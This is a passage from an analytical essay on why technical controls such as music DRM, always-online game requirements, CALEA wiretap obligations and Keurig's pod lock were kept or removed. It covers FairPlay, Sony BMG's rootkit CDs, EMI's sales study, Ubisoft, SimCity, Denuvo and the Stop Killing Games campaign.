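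A new design without the control protects users better, because nobody can restore the control with a command. As with the excavators, though, users benefit only as old devices are replaced. Gamers may replace a graphics card after a few years, but some GPS satellites have worked for more than twenty.

Outsiders also find it harder to check that a capability has been removed than that it has been switched off. Anyone with a good receiver could see the GPS error stop in May 2000, but the signal from a satellite built without Selective Availability looks the same as the signal from an older one with the error set to zero. To confirm the removal, users have to rely on the design documents, an independent inspection of the hardware, or the word of the government that bought the satellite.

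## What sales data show about the end of copy protection on music

Copy protection on a song is easier to detect than a dormant feature in a satellite, because anyone can try to play the song on another company's device. In the mid-2000s, most songs bought online would not play on other companies' devices. Apple was by far the largest seller, and its songs played on iPods but not on rival players. By the spring of 2009, Apple had dropped the protection from all the music it sold. The record labels gave up protection at different times, so their sales figures give some idea of its effect.

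### How FairPlay worked, and whom it helped

*Thoughts on Music* (2007), an open letter by Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, describes the company's DRM system, FairPlay. FairPlay encrypted each song so that the buyer could play it on up to five computers and any number of iPods. A copy posted online would not play on a stranger's computer, which lacked the key to decrypt it. The buyer's own computer needed the key, so the system worked only as long as Apple could hide the key from the person using that computer. Whenever someone found a way around FairPlay, Apple had to update the software in its store, on its customers' computers and in their iPods.

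Apple owned none of the music. Four companies (Universal, Sony BMG, Warner and EMI) controlled the distribution of more than 70% of the world's music and would not license it for sale online without DRM. If someone broke FairPlay, Apple had a few weeks to fix it before the labels could withdraw their entire catalogues. The DRM requirement came from these contracts, so Apple and the labels could end it by agreeing to new terms.

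The labels wanted to stop piracy, but FairPlay could do little to help. In 2006 online stores sold fewer than two billion protected songs, while the labels sold more than 20 billion songs on CDs with no protection. One person who copied a CD could supply its songs to every file-sharing network in the world.

FairPlay was much better at keeping customers with Apple. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jobs to DRM* (2007), Apple had 85% of US online music sales in early January 2007. Only Apple could sell songs protected with FairPlay, because it refused to license the system to other stores, saying the secrets would leak. A rival store could therefore sell to iPod owners only if its songs had no DRM. The labels insisted on DRM, which shut Apple's competitors out of the biggest part of the market.

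Jobs denied that customers were locked in. Apple had sold 90 million iPods and two billion songs by the end of 2006, or about 22 songs per iPod, and the most popular model held 1,000. If the average iPod was nearly full, less than 3% of its music came from Apple's store. But this average includes iPods that people had lost, broken or replaced, and iPods whose owners had never bought a song. Someone who had bought 500 songs at 99 cents each had spent nearly $500 on music that would not play on another company's device. Stereophile's *Is This the End of Copy Protection?* reports that Norway's consumer authority had just objected to FairPlay for this reason.

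### Sony BMG's recalled CDs

Sony BMG had also tried to protect CDs from copying. In *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, Halderman and Felten examined two programs, XCP and MediaMax, which loaded from a music disc when someone put it into a Windows computer. XCP also installed a rootkit, software that hid XCP's files from the computer's owner. It hid any file whose name began with a certain five characters, so other people's malicious programs could use it to hide too, and at least two did. More than 4.7 million discs carried XCP, and over 20 million carried MediaMax.

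The programmer Mark Russinovich revealed the rootkit on October 31, 2005. Sony BMG agreed to recall the XCP discs in November, according to InternetNews' *Sony BMG Settles FTC DRM Charges*. In January 2007 the company settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which required it to exchange affected discs for unprotected ones and to pay up to $150 to customers whose computers were damaged when they tried to remove the software. Under the settlement, Sony BMG could still sell copy-protected CDs if it labelled them clearly and got the user's consent before installing anything.

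A recall removes discs from shops but does little about those people already own. Halderman and Felten expected that people would still be putting these CDs into computers in 2026. They suggested that designers give such software a sunset date, after which it would disable itself. They thought a label would lose little, because it earns nearly all its revenue from a disc within three years of the sale. Unlike a sunset clause in a law, a sunset date in the software would stop the control itself, on every computer and without a recall.

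The protected discs also had a commercial problem because their songs would not transfer directly to an iPod. Sony BMG blamed Apple, but it gave any customer who filled in a form instructions for getting around its own protection. The customer had to burn the songs to a blank CD and then copy that CD into Apple's software. The company evidently cared more about iPod owners than about keeping its songs encrypted.

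### How the labels gave up DRM

In his letter of February 6, 2007, Jobs wrote that Apple would switch to unprotected songs "in a heartbeat" if the labels allowed it. EMI agreed, and on April 2 Apple (2007) announced that it would sell EMI's songs without DRM for $1.29 each, while the protected versions stayed at 99 cents. The unprotected files also had better sound, at twice the bit rate, and customers could upgrade songs they already owned for 30 cents each. The new files went on sale on May 30.

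Laurina Zhang (2014) interviewed Barney Wragg, who had run EMI's digital business, for *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*. He said that DRM made music cumbersome to use and had never stopped flagrant piracy. He recalled that the other labels were so surprised that they stopped inviting him to industry meetings. According to Princeton CITP's *Three Down, One to Go*, Warner's head, Edgar Bronfman, had dismissed the idea of selling unprotected songs that year as "completely without logic or merit".

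In September 2007, Amazon opened a store that sold only unprotected songs. Universal, the largest label, supplied it from the start. Warner followed in December, and all four major labels were on Amazon by early 2008. The Los Angeles Times' *Warner Music deal fortifies Apple rival* reports that Amazon charged 89 cents for about a third of its nearly three million songs and up to 99 cents for the rest. In October 2007, Apple cut its price for unprotected songs from $1.29 to 99 cents.

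Universal also sold unprotected songs through Wal-Mart and Best Buy, but not through Apple. This is strong evidence that piracy was not its only concern, because a label worried only about piracy would have had no reason to keep DRM in one shop while selling the same songs without it in three others. Other labels were fairly open about wanting a rival to Apple. Bronfman told investors in September 2007 that the industry needed "some online competition" for Apple, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ITunes' variable pricing gives Amazon's music store a leg up* (2009). In January 2008 Daring Fireball's *Music Industry, Souring on Apple, Embraces Amazon Service* (2008) quoted a New York Times report in which an unnamed record executive said he was prepared to keep restrictions on Apple's copies for six months to a year while Amazon established itself.

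Labels also used DRM as leverage in negotiations with Apple, which charged 99 cents for every protected song when some labels wanted to charge more for hits. All About Jazz's *Inside the major label negotiations with iTunes* reported that each of the three major labels that still required DRM wanted a different concession before it would let Apple drop it, and that Warner wanted variable pricing. Apple announced both changes on January 6, 2009. According to its *Changes Coming to the iTunes Store*, all four major labels had agreed to unprotected sales, and from April songs would cost 69 cents, 99 cents or $1.29, depending on what the labels charged Apple. Eight million of the store's ten million songs were available without DRM that day, and Apple promised the rest by the end of March.

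Schultz, a former Apple engineer, later argued that the labels dropped DRM because they feared Apple's growing leverage, not because they disliked DRM. Fortune's *Re-thinking Steve Jobs' Thoughts on Music 8 years later* (2014) reports his view. He had made the argument in an academic paper, and it came up again when he testified in an antitrust case over the iPod. He also speculated that Jobs knew the labels were about to change course and wrote his letter to take the credit. Universal's and Warner's conduct in 2007 and 2008 supports the claim about Apple's leverage. EMI's conduct fits that claim less well, since EMI started by selling its unprotected songs through Apple.

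Songs that people had already bought kept their DRM. Apple charged 30 cents a song, or 30% of the price of an album, to upgrade them to unprotected versions, so someone with 500 protected songs would have paid up to $150. Upgrading all two billion songs that Apple had sold by the end of 2006 would have cost customers about $600 million. Customers could also burn protected songs to a CD and copy them back, which was tedious but cost only the price of the discs. As with the Pentium III, owners had to deal with the control in what they already had.

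### Zhang's comparison of the labels

Zhang tested whether dropping DRM changed sales by comparing EMI's albums with those of other labels. EMI dropped DRM in April 2007, and the other labels did not drop it completely until April 2009, so for two years their albums gave a rough idea of how EMI's would have sold with DRM. Comparing EMI's sales before and after the change would not have been enough, because online music was growing quickly anyway and a recession began in late 2007.

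The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose sales of a typical EMI album rose from 100 to 165 over the period, while sales of a similar album from another label rose from 100 to 150. The rise to 150 would reflect changes in the whole market. EMI's album ended 10% above that level, and this gap would be the estimated effect of dropping DRM.

Zhang listed 4,063 artists on the four labels, picked 900 at random and collected everything they had released. After she excluded albums from 2007 onwards, the sample had 5,864 albums by 634 artists, with monthly US sales from Nielsen SoundScan, the industry's main sales tracker. About 17% of the observations were for EMI albums. Her model accounts for lasting differences between albums, changes that affected all albums in a given month, and each album's current sales in physical shops.

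Her main estimate is that dropping DRM raised an album's digital sales by about 10%, though given the statistical uncertainty, the increase could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%. Obscure albums account for the increase.

| Copies sold in the album's first three years | Estimated change in digital sales | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million | −8% | −32% to +24% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | −1% | −14% to +14% |
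| Under 100,000 | +24% | +13% to +36% |
| Under 25,000 | +30% | +16% to +46% |

The abstract of the published version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* gives the same average increase of 10%, but a different figure for less popular albums, 40%. The results for hits are too imprecise to rule out a substantial loss or gain.

The 10% is an average that gives every album equal weight, so it doesn't mean that EMI's total digital sales rose by 10%. Albums that sold more than a million copies made up over 69% of sales in the sample, and those that sold fewer than 50,000 made up 2%. Zhang roughly estimates the extra revenue for EMI at a little over $8 million, which is not much for a major label. Wragg recalled that EMI's digital sales had gone up by about 10% when it dropped DRM. Zhang notes that this is close to her result, but Wragg seems to have meant total sales, and he did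 not compare them with those of other labels.

Zhang thinks obscure albums sold more because easier sharing let people discover music they would not have heard on the radio. She tested this on artists who had recorded for both EMI and another label. Sales of their less popular albums on the other label also rose, by roughly 20%, even though those albums still had DRM. Listeners who discovered an artist through an unprotected EMI song may have gone on to buy the older records. But the artists could also have been gaining fans for an unrelated reason. Sales of their moderately popular albums on other labels fell by about 19%, which discovery alone does not explain.

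### What could still bias the result

The comparison depends on a single label's decision, so anything else that happened to EMI in those two years could be mistaken for an effect of removing DRM. For example, the private equity firm Terra Firma bought EMI in 2007. Zhang checked whether EMI's albums had been gaining on the others before April 2007 and found no clear upward trend. She puts more weight on the gap between hits and obscure albums, since most things that helped EMI as a whole should have helped both. This is reasonable, but a new owner that promoted the back catalogue could have produced the same gap. Her margins of error are also probably too narrow, because she treats the albums as independent evidence when a change at EMI would have affected all of its albums at once.

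EMI's unprotected songs also had better sound than the protected ones and, until October 2007, cost 30 cents more. The better sound may have attracted some buyers and the higher price may have put others off, so the estimate reflects the combined effect of all three changes. Some of the early increase could also have come from customers upgrading their old songs, if SoundScan counted upgrades as sales.

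From the autumn of 2007, Amazon sold unprotected songs from the labels Zhang used for comparison, and she could not tell which albums it carried. If dropping DRM raises sales, it would have raised the comparison albums' sales too and made the effect at EMI look smaller than it was. The distortion was probably modest, since Amazon had only a tenth of Apple's market share in February 2008, according to ITPro Today's *Amazon Gains Share of Shrinking Paid Music Market*.

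None of these problems makes it likely that dropping DRM badly damaged overall sales, which is what the labels had feared. But the study can't explain why the labels dropped DRM. EMI had no such figures when it decided, and the others seem to have had different priorities. In March 2008, Audioholics' *Amazon vs Apple* relayed a USA Today report that the change had not raised sales dramatically but had given the labels the strong second seller they had long wanted. Even that success was limited, since a year later 87% of people who paid for downloads used Apple's store and 16% used Amazon's, with some using both.

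### How dropping DRM could reduce piracy

Zhang had no data on piracy, so she could not say whether illegal copying rose or fell. Vernik, Purohit and Desai (2011), in *Music Downloads and the Flip Side of Digital Rights Management*, built a mathematical model of the choice between buying and pirating, and found that piracy can fall when copy protection is removed, even though songs become easier to copy.

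Suppose an unrestricted song is worth $1.50 to a listener, but only 80 cents with DRM, because it won't play in her car. The store charges 99 cents. A pirated copy is free and unrestricted, but she would pay $1.10 to avoid the trouble of finding it and the risk of a virus or a lawsuit, so pirating the song leaves her 40 cents better off. Buying it with DRM would leave her 19 cents worse off, so she pirates it. If the store removed the DRM, buying the song would leave her 51 cents better off, which is more than she gains from piracy, so the seller would gain a sale.

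The model also implies that less piracy does not guarantee higher profits. The label sells music both online and in physical shops, and the two compete. If removing copy protection leads one pirate to buy a 99-cent download and another customer to download two songs from a $12 CD instead of buying the CD, the label takes in less money even though piracy has fallen.

The effect of dropping DRM depends on how many pirates would ever pay for music, since someone who never would will not become a customer because the music works on more devices. Sinha, Machado and Sellman (2010), in *Don't think twice, it's all right*, used two large studies and a sample of more than 2,000 college students to estimate what they call hardcore piracy. The two models show that dropping DRM could have reduced piracy, but they don't establish whether it did.

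### Whether streaming brought DRM back

The main reason to doubt that the labels gave up DRM is that most people no longer buy songs and instead subscribe to services such as Spotify and Apple Music, which encrypt their music. Subscribers can save songs to listen to offline, but the files play only in the service's app and stop working when the subscription ends. According to the Recording Industry Association of America, streaming brought in more than 80% of US recorded-music revenue in 2024, and downloads about 2%. On this view, the labels removed DRM from a product that was about to largely disappear and kept it on the one that took over, which would make this a case of one control replacing another.

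DRM on subscriptions never went away. When Warner agreed to sell unprotected songs through Amazon in December 2007, it said it would continue to supply encrypted music to subscription services. The labels had therefore settled on a distinction between owning and renting before streaming was a large business. DRM also serves a purpose for subscriptions that it never served for sales, because without it someone could subscribe for a month, save thousands of songs, cancel and keep them all.

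Purchased downloads, however, have stayed free of DRM. Apple and Amazon were still selling them without it in 2025, even though Apple used DRM for its music subscriptions and the films it sold. Listeners who dislike DRM can still buy most music as unprotected files or on CD, though this is expensive for anyone used to having millions of songs for a monthly fee.

Purchased songs have stayed free of DRM for more than fifteen years. Most listening now takes place under DRM again, though, so for music listening as a whole the removal looks more like a partial replacement. The removal probably didn't cause this, because people moved to streaming for its price and convenience, and probably would have done so even if downloads had kept their protection. Owners of old files still benefit, because a song bought without DRM in 2009 will play on another company's device today, and would still do so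 if Apple closed its store.

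## Why game companies withdrew constant-connection requirements

Unlike a song without DRM, a game with always-online DRM stops working when the seller's server goes down, even if the buyer paid full price and always plays alone. Ubisoft, Electronic Arts and Microsoft all withdrew such requirements between 2011 and 2014, although Microsoft did so before its console went on sale.

When someone starts one of these games, the program contacts the seller's server, which confirms that the player's account owns a copy. The program then stays connected while the game runs. Kotaku Australia explained that games using Ubisoft's system stopped if the connection dropped. A fault in the player's home or an overloaded server can break the connection.

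How hard it is to remove a constant-connection requirement depends mostly on what the server does. In some games, especially single-player ones, it only checks that the player has a legitimate copy, according to the European Commission's *European Citizens' Initiative (ECI) 'Stop Destroying Videogames'* (2026). In others it also runs part of the game, for example by matching players with opponents. Deleting the check is a fairly small job, but moving the server's other work onto the player's computer can mean rewriting much of the game.

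### Ubisoft's retreat

The French publisher Ubisoft first required a constant connection for single-player PC gaming with Assassin's Creed II (Reilly, 2012, *Ubisoft Scraps Always-On DRM*). The PC version came out in March 2010, and within days an attack on Ubisoft's servers locked some buyers out of the game.

In September 2012 Stephanie Perotti, who ran Ubisoft's online games, said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Ubisoft On DRM, Piracy And PC Games* (2012) that the company had dropped its constant-connection requirement. Players would connect once, when they installed a game, and could then play offline. She said this had been the policy since June 2011. If so, the requirement lasted about 15 months, and Ubisoft waited another 15 to announce its end. Engadget's *Ubisoft doing away with 'always-on' DRM* (2012) reported, based on the site's own archive, that her date wasn't quite right. TechSpot's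 *Ubisoft scraps always-on DRM, favors one-time activation* suggested that the change came after a row over From Dust, which Ubisoft released on PC in August 2011.

Perotti explained that Ubisoft had "listened to feedback". The company had earlier said that always-online DRM clearly reduced piracy, a comment Perotti now called unfortunate. She and a colleague refused to release any data on whether the DRM had worked and would not call it a mistake, according to HotHardware's *Ubisoft Comes to Its Senses, Kills Always-On DRM Games*. Not long before the interview, Ubisoft's chief executive had put the piracy rate for its PC games at 93% to 95%, as The Mary Sue's *Ubisoft Officially Off the Always-On DRM Bandwagon* noted. If that figure was roughly right, the DRM had not done much to reduce piracy.

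PC games made up only 7% of Ubisoft's sales in the previous financial year, according to The Escapist, so neither a boycott nor a rise in PC piracy could have hurt the company very badly. Removing the requirement probably took little engineering too, because the games ran on the player's own computer and Ubisoft mainly had to change how often they checked for authorization.

The single activation was a much milder replacement for the constant connection. Players no longer depend on the server once they have installed the game, but they need it again if they buy a new computer. Ubisoft later protected some of its games with Denuvo, a commercial system that makes a game's DRM harder to break.

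### Whether SimCity needed its servers

SimCity, a city-building game from Electronic Arts' studio Maxis, came out in March 2013. The number of players overloaded the servers, and many buyers could not start the game. Roese and Meagher call the result a disaster in a business-school case study. Electronic Arts gave early buyers another game as an apology.

Earlier SimCity games had worked offline, so players asked why this one did not. Lucy Bradshaw, the head of Maxis, replied that the servers did a significant amount of the game's calculations and that an offline version would take "a significant amount of engineering work". She later said that Maxis could have built a limited offline mode but had rejected it because it didn't fit the studio's vision, according to PC Gamer's *Maxis*. She added that many people were enjoying trading and communicating with players in other cities.

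Maxis released an offline mode for SimCity in March 2014, a year after launch. PCGamesN's *When Bradshaw said offline SimCity would require significant engineering she was right* reported that work had begun in August 2013. It took more than six and a half months. In *Engineering SimCity for Offline Play*, Fox (2014), who led the work, said Maxis added the mode because players demanded it. He explained that Maxis had wanted every action in one city to affect its neighbours, so it had designed each player's computer to send all its information to the servers. His team had to rewrite core parts of the game, including the way it saved and loaded cities.

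Bradshaw was therefore right about the engineering. MCV's *Maxis details the colossal job involved in taking SimCity offline* also corrected reports that she had called an offline mode impossible. But players could build a city without the connection. Soon after launch, a player released a modified version that ran offline in a reduced form, which suggests that players' computers could already do much of the work. Maxis then released a proper offline mode.

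SimCity needed a connection for playing with other people, and because of how Maxis had first written the program. Making it run offline took months of rewriting because Maxis had chosen to route everything through its servers, and an offline mode would presumably have taken less work if the studio had planned for one. Companies and governments often defend a control by saying that the product can't work without it. SimCity shows why it is worth asking whether that is true of the product itself or only of its current design.

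### The Xbox One plan

Microsoft never put its planned connection requirement for the Xbox One into effect, so dropping it does not count as removing an installed control. *Microsoft Abandons Always-Connected Xbox One Strategy* (Tribbey, 2013) reported that the company had planned to make owners connect the console at least once every 24 hours to play games, and to limit the sharing of used games. A website reported on April 4, 2013 that the console would need a connection, and Microsoft effectively confirmed this on May 21. Twenty-nine days later, on June 19, the company abandoned the plan, about five months before the console went on sale.

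Competition with Sony explains the timing of Microsoft's reversal better than customer feedback alone does. Gamers had been complaining since April. On June 10, Sony announced that its rival console, the PlayStation 4, would have no constant-connection requirement and would cost $100 less. FutureFive Australia's *Backtracking Microsoft reshapes Xbox One* (2013) described the reversal as a bid to compete with Sony. In its announcement, Xbox (2013) thanked customers for their feedback and said it now understood how much they valued lending, reselling and playing offline. Gaudiosi's Fortune article, *Microsoft Xbox the damage has been done* (2013), attributed the change to the fierce criticism.

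Nobody owned an Xbox One yet, so Microsoft had no consoles to recall or repair. It had to give up some features that relied on the daily check, such as playing a game bought on disc without inserting the disc. OnMSFT reported that buyers still had to connect once for a software update, after which they could stay offline.

### What the companies' explanations are worth

All three companies said they had listened to their customers, which is probably true but doesn't explain much, because customers had objected from the start in every case. Ubisoft put up with the complaints for more than a year, while Microsoft gave in after a month. Microsoft faced a direct competitor and had yet to sell its product, whereas Ubisoft had already sold its games and made most of its money elsewhere. These differences may explain why Microsoft reversed sooner, but three cases are too few to prove it.

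A company also has good reasons to mention only feedback. Doing so makes it look responsive and avoids admitting that the control failed or that a rival forced the change. In the GPS case, released memos revealed a motive that officials had played down in public, but outsiders have no comparable documents from Ubisoft, Electronic Arts or Microsoft.

The companies' statements are more useful on technical matters that other people can check. Anyone could disconnect a computer from the internet in 2014 and see whether SimCity still ran. Journalists checked Perotti's date against the games Ubisoft had released since then and found it doubtful.

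### How quickly copy protection loses its value

None of these companies published figures on what its DRM was worth. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated the value of Denuvo in a study for the journal *Entertainment Computing*. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he examined 86 games that used Denuvo and were released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

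Pirates broke Denuvo within days on some games and took months on others. Volckmann treated this timing as largely random, in a passage that TweakTown quotes. If it was, the earnings of games whose protection held indicate roughly what the others would have earned if theirs had held too. He did not have sales figures, so he estimated sales from the number of player reviews and the number of people playing.

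A game lost about 20% of its revenue when pirates broke its protection in the first week, according to Slashdot's summary of the results, *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. The loss was about 5% if the protection lasted six weeks. After twelve weeks, whether the protection held made practically no difference, according to heise online's *Games*. Slashdot gives an average loss of 19% across games, while heise online gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20%.

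Most of this decline could come from the way game sales fall after release. Suppose a game's weekly revenue falls by a fifth every week, and that once pirates break the protection, they cost the seller 20% of the remaining revenue. After *t* weeks, the remaining share is 0.8^*t* of the total, so a break at that point costs the seller 0.2 × 0.8^*t* of the total.

| Weeks before the protection fails | Revenue still to come | Share of total revenue lost |
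|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | 51% | 10% |
| 6 | 26% | 5% |
| 12 | 7% | 1.4% |

This is only an illustration, but it comes close to Volckmann's estimates without assuming that piracy becomes less harmful to each week's sales. The protection loses value because fewer sales remain to be made.

Volckmann's results depend on the timing of cracks being close to random. If pirates work hardest on the most popular games, and those games also sell differently over time, the estimated effect could be too high or too low. Reviews and player counts are imperfect measures of sales. Because every game in the sample used Denuvo, the study can't measure how many customers stayed away because of it. The study is better evidence that protection loses value over time than of how much it is worth at launch.

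Because the benefit of DRM fades, publishers lose little revenue by removing it later. In the illustration, a game that would earn $10 million in total gains about $140,000 from keeping its protection after week twelve. The gain would be smaller if some customers were waiting for the DRM to be removed before buying. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove DRM by then "with minimal losses", and might gain buyers who strongly dislike it.

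Assassin's Creed II had been on sale for over a year when Ubisoft changed its policy, as had SimCity when it got its offline mode. If their sales followed a similar pattern, removing the requirement from those two games would have lost almost no sales to piracy. Ubisoft gave up more by dropping it from new games, whose most valuable weeks of sales were still ahead. Some controls stay useful for longer. For example, a lock that lets the police stop a stolen excavator is useful for as long as the machine is worth stealing.

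### Games that still need a server

A control that has lost its value can still be expensive to remove. Three months after release, the people who wrote the game are probably still available, and deleting a check may take them a few days. After ten years, the team has usually moved on and the game brings in little money, so the publisher has no commercial reason to pay for months of rewriting when turning the server off is often cheaper.

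Ubisoft shut down The Crew, a 2014 racing game, in the spring of 2024. The shutdown led to the Stop Killing Games campaign, which wants publishers to leave games playable when they end support (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026, *Stop Killing Videogames*). The campaign used the European citizens' initiative, a procedure that obliges the European Commission to respond to a petition with at least a million valid signatures and enough support in at least a quarter of the member states. According to the European Commission's *Submission and examination*, the petition had 1,294,188 verified signatures when the organisers submitted it on January 26, 2026.

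On June 16 the Commission declined to propose a law, saying it would be disproportionate. It argued that a law could interfere with copyright and trade secrets, and that publishers would have to pay for engineering, testing and renewing music or brand licences. It also warned of security risks to players once a company stops maintaining a game. The organisers had said they were asking only about games not yet developed. This weakens the engineering objection, because planning for the end of a game costs a studio much less than rebuilding one. The Commission thought that even future games might involve such costs, but did not estimate them.

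Publishers' associations told the Commission that the work could require extensive re-engineering, including removing anti-cheat systems. Consumer groups told it that single-player games that connect only to identify the player could easily keep working. Both can be right because they had different kinds of games in mind, and SimCity falls somewhere between the two kinds.

Existing EU law gives some buyers a refund. If someone pays in advance for five years and the publisher closes the game after four, the publisher owes them the price of the fifth year. Most games have no stated end date, so the refund depends on how long a buyer could reasonably have expected the game to last. The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on how to apply this test. Clear rulings in buyers' favor would make shutdowns more expensive and could give publishers a reason to pay for an offline mode.

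Some publishers already add an offline mode. Redfall, a 2023 shooter that had required a connection since its release, got one in its final update in May 2024. Ubisoft added one to The Crew 2 in October 2025, after the anger over the first game. The Commission found that few publishers do this, and that fans more often keep games going by running their own servers. The campaign has counted hundreds of shutdowns in recent years. Its list will naturally include more failures than successes, but the Commission also concluded that modern games increasingly depend on company servers.

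Many of those servers do things that players want, such as running multiplayer matches and adding new content. Buyers therefore have less reason to object until the company announces a closing date, which makes the dependence on them harder to remove than Ubisoft's DRM was. The seller can still make the game unplayable at any time by shutting the servers down, whatever the connection was originally for.

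Legislators elsewhere have not imposed a duty either. The British government said in 2025 that it had no plans to change consumer law on the subject. California's Assembly passed the Protect Our Games Act by 43 votes to 16 in May 2026, but the bill then failed in a Senate committee. According to Engadget's *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote*, four senators voted for it, three against and four abstained, so the bill lacked a majority of the committee's members. The committee agreed that it could reconsider the bill.

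The European Commission said it would begin talks by the end of 2026 on a voluntary industry code for closing games. Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026) reported in June that the campaign now hoped to amend the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law. The Commission adopted its draft of that law on November 11. Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026) reported that two industry associations called the draft unworkable the same day, but their complaint was about limits on in-game spending and on features designed to keep people playing.

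## Which conditions separate removed controls from those that stayed

In most of the removals described so far, customers could go elsewhere. To conclude that competition gets rid of controls, we would need to compare these cases with controls that stayed.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how misleading it can be to skip comparing cases with different outcomes. Scholars explaining rapid economic growth had mostly studied five successful countries (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico). Governments in all five kept trade unions weak, so the scholars concluded that suppressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed labour, and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. In East Asia alone, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth.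 Across the developing world it accounted for only 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, since a test with more variables might still support it.

*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, argues that researchers should worry about this bias even if they only want to understand a few particular cases. It adds that disputes over bias are often about how a study defines its outcome and which cases it compares. For installed controls, defining the outcome means deciding which layer has to end before a control counts as removed.

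Nobody has a list of installed controls, so researchers can't take the ideal approach of sampling them at random and seeing which ended. Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, notes that writing on paired cases tends to assume such a list. The next best approach is to compare a removed control with a similar one that stayed. A close match rules out some explanations, because whatever the two have in common can't explain why only one was removed.

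### Clipper and the wiretap law

Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in October 1994, eighteen months after the White House announced Clipper. The FBI wanted both because new telephone technology was making wiretaps harder. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2009), CALEA requires phone companies to modify their equipment, wherever reasonably achievable, so that they can carry out authorised surveillance. CALEA is compulsory for every carrier, whereas Clipper was voluntary.

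Congress authorised $500 million to pay carriers for changing equipment they had installed by January 1, 1995. Carriers generally had to pay for changes to anything newer. *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found that the FBI had spent about $450 million, nearly all on software licences. Yet the FBI estimated that only 10% to 20% of landline switches, the machines that route calls, had the software running. On mobile networks, the figure was about 50% for older switches and 90% for newer ones.

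The auditors could not vouch for these estimates because no federal agency knew how many carriers there were. Five landline carriers told the auditors that all their newer switches complied, but only 39% of their older ones did. The carriers that still had older switches to convert said they were waiting for the FBI to pay.

After more than ten years, CALEA had full legal authority but worked only patchily. The government had let key escrow fade, but it extended CALEA to broadband and internet-phone providers. The FCC, the communications regulator, gave them until May 14, 2007 to comply, and a federal appeals court upheld the extension, Converge Digest reported.

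In 2024, news broke that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had got into American phone networks. According to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the FBI has confirmed that the hackers copied some information from wiretap systems used by law enforcement. The letter lists Donald Trump and JD Vance, then candidates for president and vice president, among the targets. Opponents of built-in police access had warned of this kind of theft since the 1990s, although the letter doesn't establish that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems.

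The argument that followed was about securing the networks. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA required carriers to protect their networks from intruders. That November the FCC (2025) withdrew the ruling, saying it had misread the law. It also withdrew proposed security rules that it called ineffective. Commissioner Anna M. Gomez (2025) said in a statement that the hack had shown that companies have few incentives to fix such weaknesses. Neither the ruling nor its withdrawal affected the wiretap requirement, which was still in force 31 years after Congress passed it.

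Several differences could explain why CALEA lasted and Clipper did not. Phone companies serve domestic callers, so they could not warn of lost foreign sales as the software industry had. Every carrier had the same duty, so none lost customers to a rival without it. The police also used CALEA, and the auditors found that it helped them where the software was running. Hardly anyone had a Clipper phone to tap. Because these differences occur together, we can't tell from these two cases which one mattered.

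### Songs and films

Film studios began encrypting DVDs when the format appeared in the mid-1990s. In 1999 programmers published software that defeated the encryption. The studios kept encrypting DVDs, and went on to encrypt Blu-ray discs and online films. In 2025 Apple was still encrypting the films it sold, and the large streaming services also encrypt what they show.

Sellers therefore don't remove a control just because it protects poorly. Record labels already sold the same songs on unprotected CDs, whereas studios have hardly ever sold films in an unprotected digital form, so a viewer who dislikes DRM has almost no lawful way to avoid it. Studios also never depended on one online store as heavily as the labels depended on Apple. Many people watch a film only once, so they rent it or subscribe instead of buying it, and the labels kept DRM on music subscriptions too.

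These explanations come only from comparing the two markets. Zhang's estimates for music may not apply to films, which people buy and watch differently.

### Coffee pods and ink cartridges

Keurig's coffee machines and HP's printers are the best-matched pair. Keurig lost money on each machine and made it back on the pods, according to Semafor's *‘Our favorite monopolists’* (2025), which draws on internal documents from a lawsuit. HP does much the same with printers and ink, according to Futurum Group's *Despite Customer Anger, HP Stands by Its Cartridge Authentication System*. Each company therefore had a strong reason to keep other makers' refills out of its machines.

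Keurig's main patent on its pods expired in 2012. Executives told the board that each percentage point of market share the company lost would cost it $35 million a year. Keurig then released a new machine, the Keurig 2.0, with a scanner that checked each pod for a special ink and rejected pods without it. The company described the scanner as a way to offer a wider range of drinks, but in a 2013 email quoted by Semafor, one of its directors wrote that the change would "do nothing to benefit the consumer". Keurig also stopped selling a refillable pod that let people use their own coffee.

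In May 2015, Fortune (2015) reported that sales of the machines had fallen by 23% and that Keurig would bring back the refillable pod. Techdirt's *Keurig CEO Sort Of (But Not Really) Apologizes* pointed out at the time that the company had not clearly promised to drop the lock, though many people took the news as the end of it. Semafor reports that Keurig left the scanner out of models sold after 2017, partly because it did not work reliably. The lock therefore outlasted the worst of the publicity by at least two years, and the scanner's unreliability may have contributed as much to its removal as customers' anger did.

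Keurig's rivals did not regain their market share after Keurig removed the scanner. They had won 14% of a $3.7 billion market by mid-2014, according to VTDigger, but Semafor puts their share at less than 5% in 2025. Exclusive contracts are a likely reason. In 2013 Vistar, which stocks office kitchens, agreed to distribute only Keurig's pods. The roaster Peet's spent a year trying to assemble other distributors, then gave up and hired Keurig to make its pods.

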